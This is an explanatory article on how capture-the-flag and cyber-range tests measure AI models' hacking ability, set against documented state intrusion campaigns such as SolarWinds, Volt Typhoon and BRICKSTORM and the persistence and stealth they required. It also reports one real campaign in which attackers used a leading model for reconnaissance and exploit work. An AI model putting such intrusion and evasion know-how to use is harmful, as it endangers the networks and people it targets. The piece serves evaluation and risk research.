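# The gap between capture-the-flag cyber tests of AI and months-long intrusion campaigns

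## What capture-the-flag tests and intrusion campaigns are

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking puzzle in which the solver exploits a weakness in a prepared computer system or set of files to recover a hidden string of text, the flag. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and governments have used these puzzles to measure how well AI models can hack. An intrusion campaign is a sustained effort to enter an organisation's network, stay there and reach a goal such as stealing documents or disabling equipment. States that break into networks for espionage or sabotage have often kept their access for months or years. The measurements of AI come mostly from short puzzles and, since 2025, from simulated company networks. Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to campaigns.

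### How a challenge works

CTF contests are much older than their use on AI. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) traces them to the DEF CON hacker conference in 1993 and describes two styles. In a Jeopardy contest, players solve separate puzzles, each with its own flag. In an attack-defence contest, teams protect their own systems while attacking those of their opponents. The first suites that researchers ran on AI were in the Jeopardy style. One human contest, picoCTF, drew 46,052 registered teams in 2019, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). Carnegie Mellon University runs it for school pupils, but anyone can enter. That year it set 124 problems over two weeks, and 13 teams solved them all.

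A very easy challenge might give the player a file of gibberish and explain that someone has shifted every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The player tries the 25 possible shifts until one produces English text containing a string such as flag{autumn-leaves}. The player submits that string, and the challenge ends when a program confirms that it matches the stored answer.

Harder challenges replace the file with a running server and the alphabet trick with a real programming error, but they have the same parts. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) specifies each task with a description of the goal, a set of starter files and an evaluator, which is a program that checks the answer. The right string scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Because this score doesn't show how far a player got, *Cybench* also breaks tasks into subtasks, such as naming the file that contains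 the error, and gives partial credit for those.

Before a capture-the-flag challenge starts, its maker has ensured that a weakness exists, that a route leads to the flag, and that the player will know on reaching it. An intruder in a real network has none of these assurances. Builders of test suites work hard to provide them. Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges and validated 200, checking by hand that each was still solvable, and Zhang and colleagues attached a working solution to every task. Evaluators treat tasks that lack these guarantees as defective, and *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) dropped 10 faulty tasks from one older suite.

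### When the player is an AI model

A language model on its own only produces text. To attempt a challenge, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model that runs commands and tools in a loop towards a goal is called an agent. Zhang and colleagues built a loop in which the model wrote a response containing one command, and the software ran that command on a machine with security tools and added the output to the model's memory for the next turn. The memory held only the original instructions and the last three exchanges. The agent continued until it submitted an answer or used up its 15 turns.

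A score reflects both the model and its scaffold, so changing the scaffold can change the result. Zhang and colleagues tested two models with four scaffolds, counting the best of three attempts. With a more flexible terminal, GPT-4o fell from 17.5% of tasks to 10%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20%. The suite has 40 tasks, so GPT-4o solved three fewer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one more, which is thin evidence about which scaffold is better.

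Evaluators also set a token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. A token is a word or part of one, and the budget serves as a measure of computing effort. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues capped most models' input at 6,000 tokens and output at 2,000. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt for the easier CTF challenges, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for simulated networks. The model was still making progress on those networks when it reached the limit, so a failure at a given budget may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens.

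### From school contests to AI benchmarks

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first CTF suite for language models, with 100 picoCTF challenges, each packaged as an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) puts the material at high-school level, and the people who built the suite took 3.5 minutes per task on average. Shao and colleagues used 200 university-level challenges from New York University's annual contest. Cybench, released in August 2024, has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. Without help, the best models of that year solved none of the Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Scores have since risen so much that RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) suggests CTFs may be approaching saturation, the point at which a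 test can no longer distinguish between strong models.

Evaluators had practical reasons for choosing these puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI often has only a short time with a new model before its release. A test that a computer can mark by matching a string suits that schedule well. The test is also easy to repeat, because evaluators can start a fresh copy of the challenge in a container, a sealed-off software environment, for each new attempt.

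Public contests also provide a human baseline, the measured or estimated time a human expert needs for a task. For each challenge, Cybench uses the time the first team took to solve it in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This baseline is demanding because it reflects the fastest team rather than a typical one.

Players post solutions to public challenges online, so a model may have been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues note that, in the university-level suite, Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. This does not prove that the model had memorised solutions, because the 2023 finals may have been harder. AISI commissioned its own challenges before it adapted public ones, though the reason Ghanem gives is that its staff thought they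 knew better than contest organisers which risks they wanted to model.

### Other kinds of test

Some researchers have kept the automatic marking but replaced the puzzles with real software. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), who regard CTFs as idealised, built *CyberGym* from 1,507 flaws already found and repaired in 188 widely used programs. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, often thousands of files, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. A checker runs the input on both versions, and the agent succeeds if only the unrepaired one crashes. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that comparable work takes human experts about 5 hours. The best agents solved roughly 20% of the tasks when the suite appeared. The security company depthfirst, in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, now treats differences between 90% and 95% as noise near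 a ceiling, and the same Berkeley group has published a successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026). Although the software is real, the task covers only one step of an attack. It involves only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, and it ends when the program crashes, with no network to enter.

Attack-defence contests add an opponent that can react, which Jeopardy puzzles lack. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that must find holes in rival systems, patch the same kinds of hole in their own and keep their services running throughout. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reported the first controlled trial of AI agents in this format. But every team knows from the start that it is under attack, while an espionage campaign depends on the target not knowing.

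A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where someone can attempt a whole attack. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a guide from the US standards agency, describes ranges chiefly as places to train people and test security products. Ghanem argues for building them for AI, starting with what CTFs leave out. A typical challenge runs on a handful of Linux containers that can all connect to one another. It has few false trails and needs little exploration, partly because human players would find such work boring. It also hardly ever includes the monitoring that a real company would have. A range can add Windows machines, firewalls between parts of the network, and documents that only make sense alongside information found elsewhere in the network.

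AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps in nine milestones and ends with the theft of data from a protected internal database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). AISI estimates that the work would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts and colleagues, 2026) pairs it with a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and by May 2026 AISI had seen one model complete both. Neither range has active defenders, meaning people or automated systems that watch a network and respond to an intruder during the attack, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. According to Ghanem, AISI's ranges as of early 2025 also assumed an intruder who had just got in.

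### The stages of an intrusion campaign

The best-known description of an intrusion in stages comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, were writing about well-resourced groups that run "multi-year intrusion campaigns", and they borrowed the military term "kill chain" for a sequence that fails if any one link breaks. Their chain has seven links:

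1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses and studies a target.
2. Weaponisation: the intruder prepares a harmful file or program.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, for instance by email.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs on a machine there.
5. Installation: the code leaves a way back in.
6. Command and control: the intruder opens a channel for directing the machine from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines.

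An intrusion is one pass through the chain, and a campaign usually contains many. Hutchins and colleagues show how analysts link them, using three malicious emails that Lockheed Martin's staff received on March 3, 4 and 23, 2009. The last came from a new sender, had a new subject and exploited a flaw that neither the software's maker nor the defenders had known about, yet all three carried the same hidden program for getting back in. Over nearly three weeks, the intruder changed approach and the defenders stopped every attempt, partly because they had learned from the earlier ones.

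MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed scheme called ATT&CK, a knowledge base of intruders' methods drawn from real-world observation (MITRE, 2026). MITRE defines a campaign as intrusion activity it can group by period, targets and objectives. Its *Updates* for October 2026 list 57 campaigns against enterprise networks and 15 tactics, MITRE's term for an intruder's reasons for acting. The framework had 14 tactics until April 2026, when MITRE split "defense evasion" into hiding from defenders and disabling their tools.

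A typical Jeopardy challenge involves only some of the tactics that MITRE lists, judging by the task descriptions in Cybench and NYU CTF Bench and by Ghanem's account.

| Tactic | The intruder's aim | In a typical CTF challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | Little; the description supplies most of it |
| Resource development | Set up the means for an attack | No; the tools are already there |
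| Initial access | Get into the network | Often, on one server |
| Execution | Run malicious code | Often |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold, the first access inside | No |
| Privilege escalation | Gain higher permissions | Sometimes |
| Stealth | Hide and look like normal activity | No |
| Defense impairment | Break the defenders' tools | No |
| Credential access | Steal account names and passwords | Sometimes |
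| Discovery | Work out the surroundings | On a small scale |
| Lateral movement | Move through the network | Rarely |
| Collection | Gather the data wanted | Only the flag |
| Command and control | Direct compromised machines | Rarely |
| Exfiltration | Get the data out | No; submitting the string is enough |
| Impact | Disrupt or destroy | No |

Of the 200 capture-the-flag challenges in NYU CTF Bench, 118 concern cryptography, forensics or taking programs apart to see how they work, and many of those give the player nothing to break into. Another 58 are in the two categories closest to breaking into a machine, which are web security and the exploitation of compiled programs.

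Zhang and colleagues accept that each CTF typically demonstrates one skill in isolation, but argue that carefully chosen CTFs can still be effective proxies for real hacking. AISI is more cautious, noting that even its expert-level challenges test specific skills in isolation, while real attacks chain together dozens of steps over hours, days or weeks. The gaps in the table are also in the areas where time matters most. Persistence and stealth largely determine an intruder's dwell time, the interval between first access and discovery, and a CTF that ends when the flag is found has no dwell time to measure. It is unclear whether an agent's success at recovering nearly every flag can predict how it would fare over months inside a network whose owners would remove it as soon as they noticed it.

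## What documented state campaigns have required

Government advisories, victims' statements and reports by companies that investigate break-ins describe several state campaigns in some detail. Investigators reconstruct these campaigns from the traces the intruders left, so the published accounts are better on dates than on the intruders' reasoning. They are still the closest thing to a standard for judging the tests of AI.

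### Ukraine's power grid, 2015

On December 23, 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. E-ISAC, a power-industry body that shares security information, and SANS, a training institute, compiled the main public account, *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from published material. According to the law firm Hunton's summary of that account, *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, the intruders began studying the systems about six months beforehand and then carried out their attacks within 30 minutes of one another.

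The campaign against Ukraine's power grid began in an ordinary way, with a malicious email, according to Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack*, and the intruders then spent months inside three regional distribution companies, learning how their control networks worked. Investigators quoted in eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber-Attack* concluded that the malware left on the network could not have caused the blackout. The intruders caused it by operating the companies' own control software, which takes knowledge of a particular grid as well as access to it.

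Six months of preparation had a modest effect. The companies restored power in six hours by sending engineers to operate the substations by hand, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025). The grid suffered little damage, though more than two months later the companies still couldn't control the substations remotely. Three other organisations were attacked, but their operations weren't disrupted. Nobody had to detect the campaign, because it ended in a blackout at a time the intruders had chosen. Ukrainian officials accused Russia, while US reports at the time avoided naming a state.

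### SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020

The company SolarWinds sells Orion, software that organisations use to manage their networks. In 2020 some Orion updates contained a backdoor, a hidden program that gives an intruder remote access, and customers installed it without knowing. The US government attributed the campaign to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Most of the dates here come from *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO.

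- January 2019: the intruders are inside SolarWinds' own network by this date.
- October 2019: they test whether they can alter an Orion release, after what SolarWinds describes as at least nine months of research and surveillance.
- February 2020: they begin adding the real backdoor.
- Late March to early June 2020: customers can download the altered updates.
- May 2020: hands-on work inside selected customers' networks probably begins, by the estimate in Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021).
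- June 2020: the intruders remove their code from SolarWinds' systems, still undetected.
- November 2020: a security company finds evidence of the campaign, which it makes public in December.

The intrusion was discovered 22 months after the first known access, and no customer could have installed the backdoor during the first 14 of those months. Once installed, the backdoor lay dormant for about two weeks and then sent back information about the system it was on, and the intruders decided whether to go further.

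Nearly 18,000 customers could have received an altered SolarWinds update, but the company estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. The intruders were somewhat less selective than these numbers suggest, because the 18,000 includes customers who never installed the update and others whose servers had no internet connection. Microsoft infers from the removal of the malicious code in June that the intruders had enough interesting targets by then and wanted to concentrate on them, which fits the rest of the timeline.

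Schneier (2023), in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, discusses reporting that the US Department of Justice came across the SolarWinds intrusion six months before it became public but did not understand what it was seeing. In January 2021 SolarWinds dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, but it later found signs of the intruders from around the start of 2019. The company never established how they first got in.

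### Volt Typhoon in US infrastructure

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government regards as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US cyber defence agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partners in four other countries. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water.

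The group studied each organisation at length before breaking in, including its security measures and key IT staff. Once it held working accounts, it did very little with this access. Over the following years it returned to the same organisations to check that it could still get in, and sometimes took fresh copies of account credentials. It probably copied credentials from three servers at one victim over four years, and it copied them twice in nine months at another. CISA suspects that the operators sometimes avoided using stolen accounts outside the victim's working hours, when a login would have looked odd.

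In their advisory, CISA and its partners concluded "with high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis. They based this partly on the group's behaviour and choice of targets, including what it left alone, which did not fit ordinary spying. In one confirmed case the intruders had reached a control system and were in a position to reach a second. No disruption had followed, so the advisory is evidence that the group could keep its access, but much weaker evidence that it could have used that access effectively.

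The US agencies learned much of this while helping victims respond, and first published details with industry partners in May 2023. Five years is exceptionally long, but some victims were small organisations with limited cybersecurity, where an intruder can more easily go unnoticed.

### BRICKSTORM

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that Google's investigators found in a series of espionage intrusions. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues attributed the intrusions to a suspected China-linked group and closely related groups in *Another BRICKSTORM* (2025). Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had responded to such intrusions since March 2025, most often at law firms, technology companies and firms that provide software or outsourced services. The intruders had gone undetected for an average of 393 days.

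The intruders stayed in a network for an average of 393 days. In many cases this was longer than the victim kept its logs, so investigators could no longer see how the intruders had entered. The intruders chose parts of the network that their victims monitored poorly. They often aimed to read the email of particular people, including developers, system administrators and people who worked on matters of interest to the Chinese state. Yoder and colleagues think some victims may also have been useful as a way to reach their customers. The intruders therefore probably spent most of their time keeping access and collecting information, though the published average doesn't divide the time by stage.

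Several organisations discovered the backdoor by searching their backups, in some cases after the intruders had deleted it from the live system.

### How long intruders usually stay

Most intrusions are much shorter than these campaigns. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Published figures for long campaigns measure several different things.

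| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 14 days | Median dwell time for all intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 |
| 122 days | Median for the espionage cases among them |
| 393 days | Average for the BRICKSTORM intrusions |
| About 22 months | SolarWinds' own network, from first known access to discovery |
| At least 5 years | Volt Typhoon's footholds at some victims |

The overall median dwell time is low largely because it includes criminals. Of the intruder groups Mandiant observed in 2025, 41% were financially motivated and 16% were espionage groups. A ransomware gang locks up its victim's data and demands payment, so it has to announce itself, which ends the dwell time. Victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers in 44% of ransomware cases and 14% of all cases. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes criminals and spies as moving in opposite directions, with criminals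 seeking immediate impact and spies seeking persistence. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median from 11 to 14 days mainly to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, each of which had a median of 122 days.

Half of the espionage cases in Mandiant's figures were discovered within 122 days, well short of the 393-day average for BRICKSTORM. A few very long cases raise an average more than a median, and investigators singled out the BRICKSTORM intrusions partly because they had lasted so long. Famous campaigns are therefore a poor guide to the typical one, though they may give a fair idea of what the most capable groups can do.

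Dwell time figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found. According to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*, Google warned that companies might keep finding traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two more years. The longest intrusions are the most likely to be missing. When logs have expired, investigators may also date the first access too late, as SolarWinds did at first. Some of the bias probably runs the other way. A company that removes an intruder on the first day has little reason to hire Mandiant, so the quickest failures are missing too.

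### What the operators had to do well

An intruder who wants to stay for months has to be able to leave a working foothold alone. The intruder also has to maintain access, which is gradually lost as people change their passwords and companies replace machines. Volt Typhoon's operators had to notice when their credentials were getting old and renew them, while doing nothing else that might draw attention. The SolarWinds intruders had access for months before they tried to alter anything.

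Intruders who stay in a network for a long time also encounter defenders and have to adapt. *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever* (Zetter, 2023) describes how investigators removed the group later linked to SolarWinds from one victim's network and soon found it back inside. The group had returned through another backdoor, which it had planted three years earlier and not needed until then. "We shut down one door, and they quickly went to the other," the investigator Steven Adair told Zetter. Yoder and colleagues report something similar from a BRICKSTORM case. After the victim began investigating, the intruders installed a new copy of the backdoor set to stay silent until a date months away, evidently to outlast the investigation.

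In the first episode, the group had prepared for eviction long in advance, while in the second it reacted to events within the victim's network. An agent could conceivably manage one of these kinds of adaptation and fail at the other.

Intruders also have to use what they learn in one stage of a campaign to carry out the next. The SolarWinds intruders had to enter the supplier, understand how it built its software, alter a release without breaking it, choose among the customers who installed it, and then work inside each of those networks. If they had failed at the supplier, they could not have used its software to reach any of those customers. The intruders in Ukraine had to prepare at three companies and then act at all of them within half an hour.

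However, different groups can carry out different stages. Mandiant found that criminals increasingly split the work, with one group obtaining access and another exploiting it. The median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. This division seems to suit ransomware, where almost any victim with money will do, but it is harder to picture in a campaign where someone must remember a year later why a particular mailbox mattered.

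Judgement under uncertainty is the hardest of these needs to observe, because investigators can see what intruders did but have to guess what alternatives they considered. The SolarWinds intruders had to choose targets from thousands of candidates with limited information. Volt Typhoon's operators had to judge what normal behaviour looked like in an unfamiliar organisation. CISA quotes an industry report's assessment that some of their commands "appear to be exploratory or experimental", because the operators adjusted and repeated them several times.

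The operators of these long campaigns may still have made mistakes. Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview with a cyber conflict researcher at ETH Zurich who has studied past operations, notes in its introduction that these operations often look messier and less successful than media coverage suggests. An intruder can make mistakes for years if the victim isn't watching, and the Justice Department's experience with SolarWinds suggests that even a victim who notices something may not recognise what it is.

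### Smeets on why states struggle

Smeets argues that patience, adaptation, chaining and judgement, which one very good hacker could have, are not enough. In his book *No Shortcuts*, he asks why so many states have announced military cyber forces and so few seem to use them. Nakayama (2023), reviewing the book, names the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples of the few that actively run operations.

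Smeets lists five requirements: people, exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software), toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure. In an article for War on the Rocks, he ranks people first. Besides hackers, a cyber command needs linguists, analysts, strategists, lawyers, office staff and consultants who know the subject of a particular operation. He thinks commentators pay too much attention to exploits for flaws nobody else has discovered. An attacker who knows the target better than its owner does can do a lot with a publicly known flaw.

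The intrusions into Ukrainian electricity companies required someone who understood how those companies distributed power, and the BRICKSTORM intruders needed people who could read stolen email and recognise what was valuable in it. Published accounts of intrusions tend to leave this work out, because most of it happens in an office far from the victim's network.

According to American University's review, *No Shortcuts*, organisational structure can help a campaign by bringing resources and knowledge together, or hinder it by blurring the line between military operations and espionage. Blurring that line makes exposure more likely and may lead other states to see spying as preparation for an attack. In the case of Volt Typhoon, for example, US agencies had to infer the group's intent from its behaviour, and they judged that it was preparing for an attack.

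A reviewer for Lawfare disputes how far the argument extends, saying that states are already very well organised for some of these tasks and have long practised espionage. The reviewer thinks they may lag in offensive doctrine, meaning worked-out principles for using cyber operations to gain a military advantage. The objection seems right about SolarWinds and BRICKSTORM, which were spying, and an intelligence service already has the linguists and analysts that a new cyber command would have to recruit. It has less force for Ukraine, where the intruders wanted a physical effect.

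The small number of active states is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a state that could run campaigns may choose not to, or may run them without being caught. Smeets's account of what a cyber force needs is more convincing than any count of the states that have one.

### Maschmeyer's trilemma

Lennart Maschmeyer, also at ETH Zurich, offers a different explanation for slow campaigns. In his view, cyber operations are a form of subversion, because they secretly exploit weaknesses in a system that belongs to someone else. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that such operations face a trade-off between three things:

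- speed, or how quickly the operation produces its effect;
- intensity, or how great the effect is;
- control, or how far the operators can direct what happens.

The speed of an operation, the size of its effects and the intruder's control over them are negatively correlated, so an operation that gains in one tends to lose in the others. An intruder first has to study a target and find a suitable weakness, and Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* gives this reconnaissance as a reason operations cannot be fast. Hurrying means knowing less about the system, which makes mistakes and discovery more likely. A large effect usually requires deeper access, and the longer an intruder takes to get it, the more chances defenders have to discover the intrusion. The German podcast Percepticon, which interviewed Lennart Maschmeyer, describes a choice between quick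 operations with small effects that are hard to control, and operations with severe effects, such as blackouts, that take very long to prepare and are vulnerable to countermeasures.

The Ukrainian blackout closely fits Maschmeyer's theory, as the attackers spent about six months on reconnaissance and cut power for six hours. It is not an independent test, though, because Maschmeyer developed the theory with a case study of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. SolarWinds is harder to assess against the theory. The intruders reached a very large number of networks and, according to GAO, could have used that access for far more destructive operations. They never tried, so nobody knows how much control they would have kept.

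Maschmeyer concludes from the trilemma that cyber operations have limited strategic value. Healey (2022) objected that this ignores several key factors. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) accepted that states can use cyber operations in many strategic settings, but held that the trade-off applies in all of them because they all depend on secret exploitation. Operations therefore tend to be less effective when a state's goals are more important and urgent. The disagreement is mainly about how useful operations are to states. A spying campaign can be slow and have no visible effect but still be very valuable to the state that runs it, so "limited utility" is a strange description of SolarWinds even if the trade-off is real.

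The length of state campaigns may also partly reflect how agencies work rather than how hard the task is. An article in War on the Rocks about US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, accepts that speed competes with control and intensity. But it attributes the command's slowness to organisational habits inherited from the National Security Agency, where operations unfolded over months and years. According to the article, operations that could help within hours take weeks or months, although the technology does not require this. If this is correct, a differently organised attacker could be faster.

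The published cases aren't enough to determine how much of the time falls into each category. In Ukraine, the attackers seem to have spent the months learning a complicated system, which any attacker would have had to do somehow. Volt Typhoon's years had more to do with waiting for a crisis, and greater skill would not have made the crisis come sooner.

### Calendar time and working time

Dwell time can't be compared directly with the human baselines in tests of AI, because it measures calendar days and they measure hours of work. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours for its best-known cyber range, while the average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasted 393 days. An operator who spent one hour a week on a victim for that long would have done 56 hours of work, less than three times AISI's estimate.

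That example is invented, but the documented cases include a lot of idle time. The SolarWinds backdoor did nothing for its first two weeks on a customer's machine. Volt Typhoon's operators were mostly inactive once they had what they wanted, and the BRICKSTORM copy with the delayed start would have needed no attention for months. Some of the remaining time is spent on quiet collection, in which an intruder periodically copies new email and leaves.

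Other long periods were filled with work. Microsoft estimates that the SolarWinds intruders spent about a month choosing victims and preparing separate tools and communication channels for them. They then worked in many networks over the same months, perhaps with several people active at once, so one calendar day could include many person-days of work. SolarWinds described nine months of research and surveillance but did not say whether this occupied one person occasionally or a whole team.

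Some intruders appear to keep office hours. In the cases that Microsoft examined, they placed new programs on victims' machines between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. UTC. Yoder and colleagues found that the BRICKSTORM group operated mainly between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. But intruders can choose their hours to mislead, and investigators cannot tell from either pattern how many people were working. A victim's logs also do not record the time intruders spend elsewhere writing tools, reading stolen documents or waiting for a superior's approval.

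The working time in a campaign is therefore much shorter than its dwell time in some cases and could be longer in others. A campaign of several years may consist of tasks that each take a few hours, which is closer to what AI evaluators already measure. But the gaps between those tasks create additional work. CISA describes Volt Typhoon as continuing to devote resources to keeping its access and understanding its victims' networks as they changed. An operator who returns after nine months has to know what the last visit found and work out what has changed since.

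## Two opposed readings of the test scores

An AI model that recovers most of the flags in an expert-level test clearly has some hacking skill, but researchers disagree about how much. Some think the scores make models look more dangerous than they are, because the tests are tidy, cover few stages of an attack and often reuse challenges whose solutions are online. Others think the scores make models look weaker than they are, because evaluators cut attempts short and the tests have too few hard problems left. Both can be true, and AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models with private hacking challenges, have each published evidence for both.

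### Skill and risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) objects that many papers treat a completed task as direct evidence of danger. It starts from how engineers usually assess risk, which is to identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how bad the consequences would be. Choosing a skill to test identifies a hazard. The score helps a little in estimating how often it will occur, since attackers are more likely to use a model that works reliably. But it can't show whether attackers would find the model worth using, or how much harm they would do with it.

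In their account, whether attackers adopt a tool depends on how much money it saves, how many more targets it lets them attack at once, how little expertise it needs, and whether it gets past existing defences at least as well as their current methods. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many more people can now attack.

Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and several studies had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain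 names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably never what limited phishing. They also cite an argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, researchers who measured how fluently a model writes were not measuring how much it would help scammers.

The phishing figures are weaker evidence than they look. They stop in 2024, and counting attacks would miss a change in quality, such as better emails sent to the same number of people. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology.

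To show how their framework changes a conclusion, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions that an intruder might ask a chatbot during ordinary work, phrased so that their purpose wasn't obvious, and put them to three leading models of the time. The models answered at least 90% of the questions instead of refusing. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were right a little over half the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro a third of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, although the numbers might seem alarming on their own. The help made known techniques quicker to learn and use, but it didn't let a novice carry out a whole attack or let anyone attack far more targets. The rating was a judgement made without numbers for adoption or harm, so another analyst could reasonably have rated the risk differently.

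Lukošiūtė and Swanda also give the main objection to their argument, which is that nobody can reliably predict which skills will become threatening. A small change in technology can make an impractical attack practical, so on this view researchers should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda agree that their framework is probably missing important factors, but answer that researchers have limited time and need some way of choosing what to work on. They name developments that would worry them more, such as a freely downloadable model that answered their questions much more accurately, or an easily available tool that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack.

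Some evidence of adoption has appeared since. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* points to a real campaign, GTG-1002, in which a skilled team used a leading model to do reconnaissance, develop exploits and handle data. People still chose the targets and checked the model's output, which was sometimes wrong. At least one capable group therefore thought a model was worth using, though a single case doesn't show how common such use is.

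The argument from adoption is also weakest for attackers who run long campaigns. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that AI agents often needed custom scaffolding and took great skill to build, which would put off an opportunistic criminal, but an intelligence service has people who can build them. More fundamentally, their argument is about risk, and a model might have every skill its score suggests yet pose little risk because nobody misuses it. Critics who think the scores exaggerate the skill itself need other evidence.

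### Stages that the tests leave out

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked which parts of an attack evaluators were testing and which parts mattered most in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's and Mandiant's records of other incidents. From these they chose seven representative types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service (overloading a system until it stops working).

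For each type, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most time, effort or knowledge from an attacker. They used Mandiant's detailed timelines of past intrusions and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was, relative to the others, in historical cases. They reasoned that AI would change an attack most by making a demanding stage easy, so a good test should concentrate on those stages. They then chose 50 unpublished challenges that matched these bottlenecks from a library built by the company Pattern Labs.

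*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* concludes that existing tests focus heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlook evasion and persistence. But on the paper's 50 challenges, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in one of the neglected areas.

| Group of skills | Success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|
| Operational security, including avoiding detection | 40% |
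| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6% |

The model solved 11 challenges overall, including 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in commands or kept trying minor variations of an approach that had failed. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did better at operational security tasks because they depended less on long sequences of perfect syntax.

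This result complicates the argument from coverage. If models are better at the neglected skills than at the commonly tested ones, the gaps in coverage would make the scores understate their ability. But 50 challenges spread over four groups leave few in each, and the model had only 30 commands per challenge. Avoiding detection during such a short task is also very different from avoiding it for 393 days, the average for the BRICKSTORM intruders. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also long out of date. Given these limits, its 40% is mainly a reason not to assume that models must be weak at untested skills.

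*On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, by Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, compares six benchmarks with MITRE's catalogue of intruders' tactics and similarly finds their coverage partial and uneven, particularly for what happens after an intruder gets in. Many of the benchmarks it reviews take challenges from training platforms, whose designers make the systems obviously vulnerable and include hints. Researchers also rarely explain clearly how they chose their challenges, which leaves room for favourable selection.

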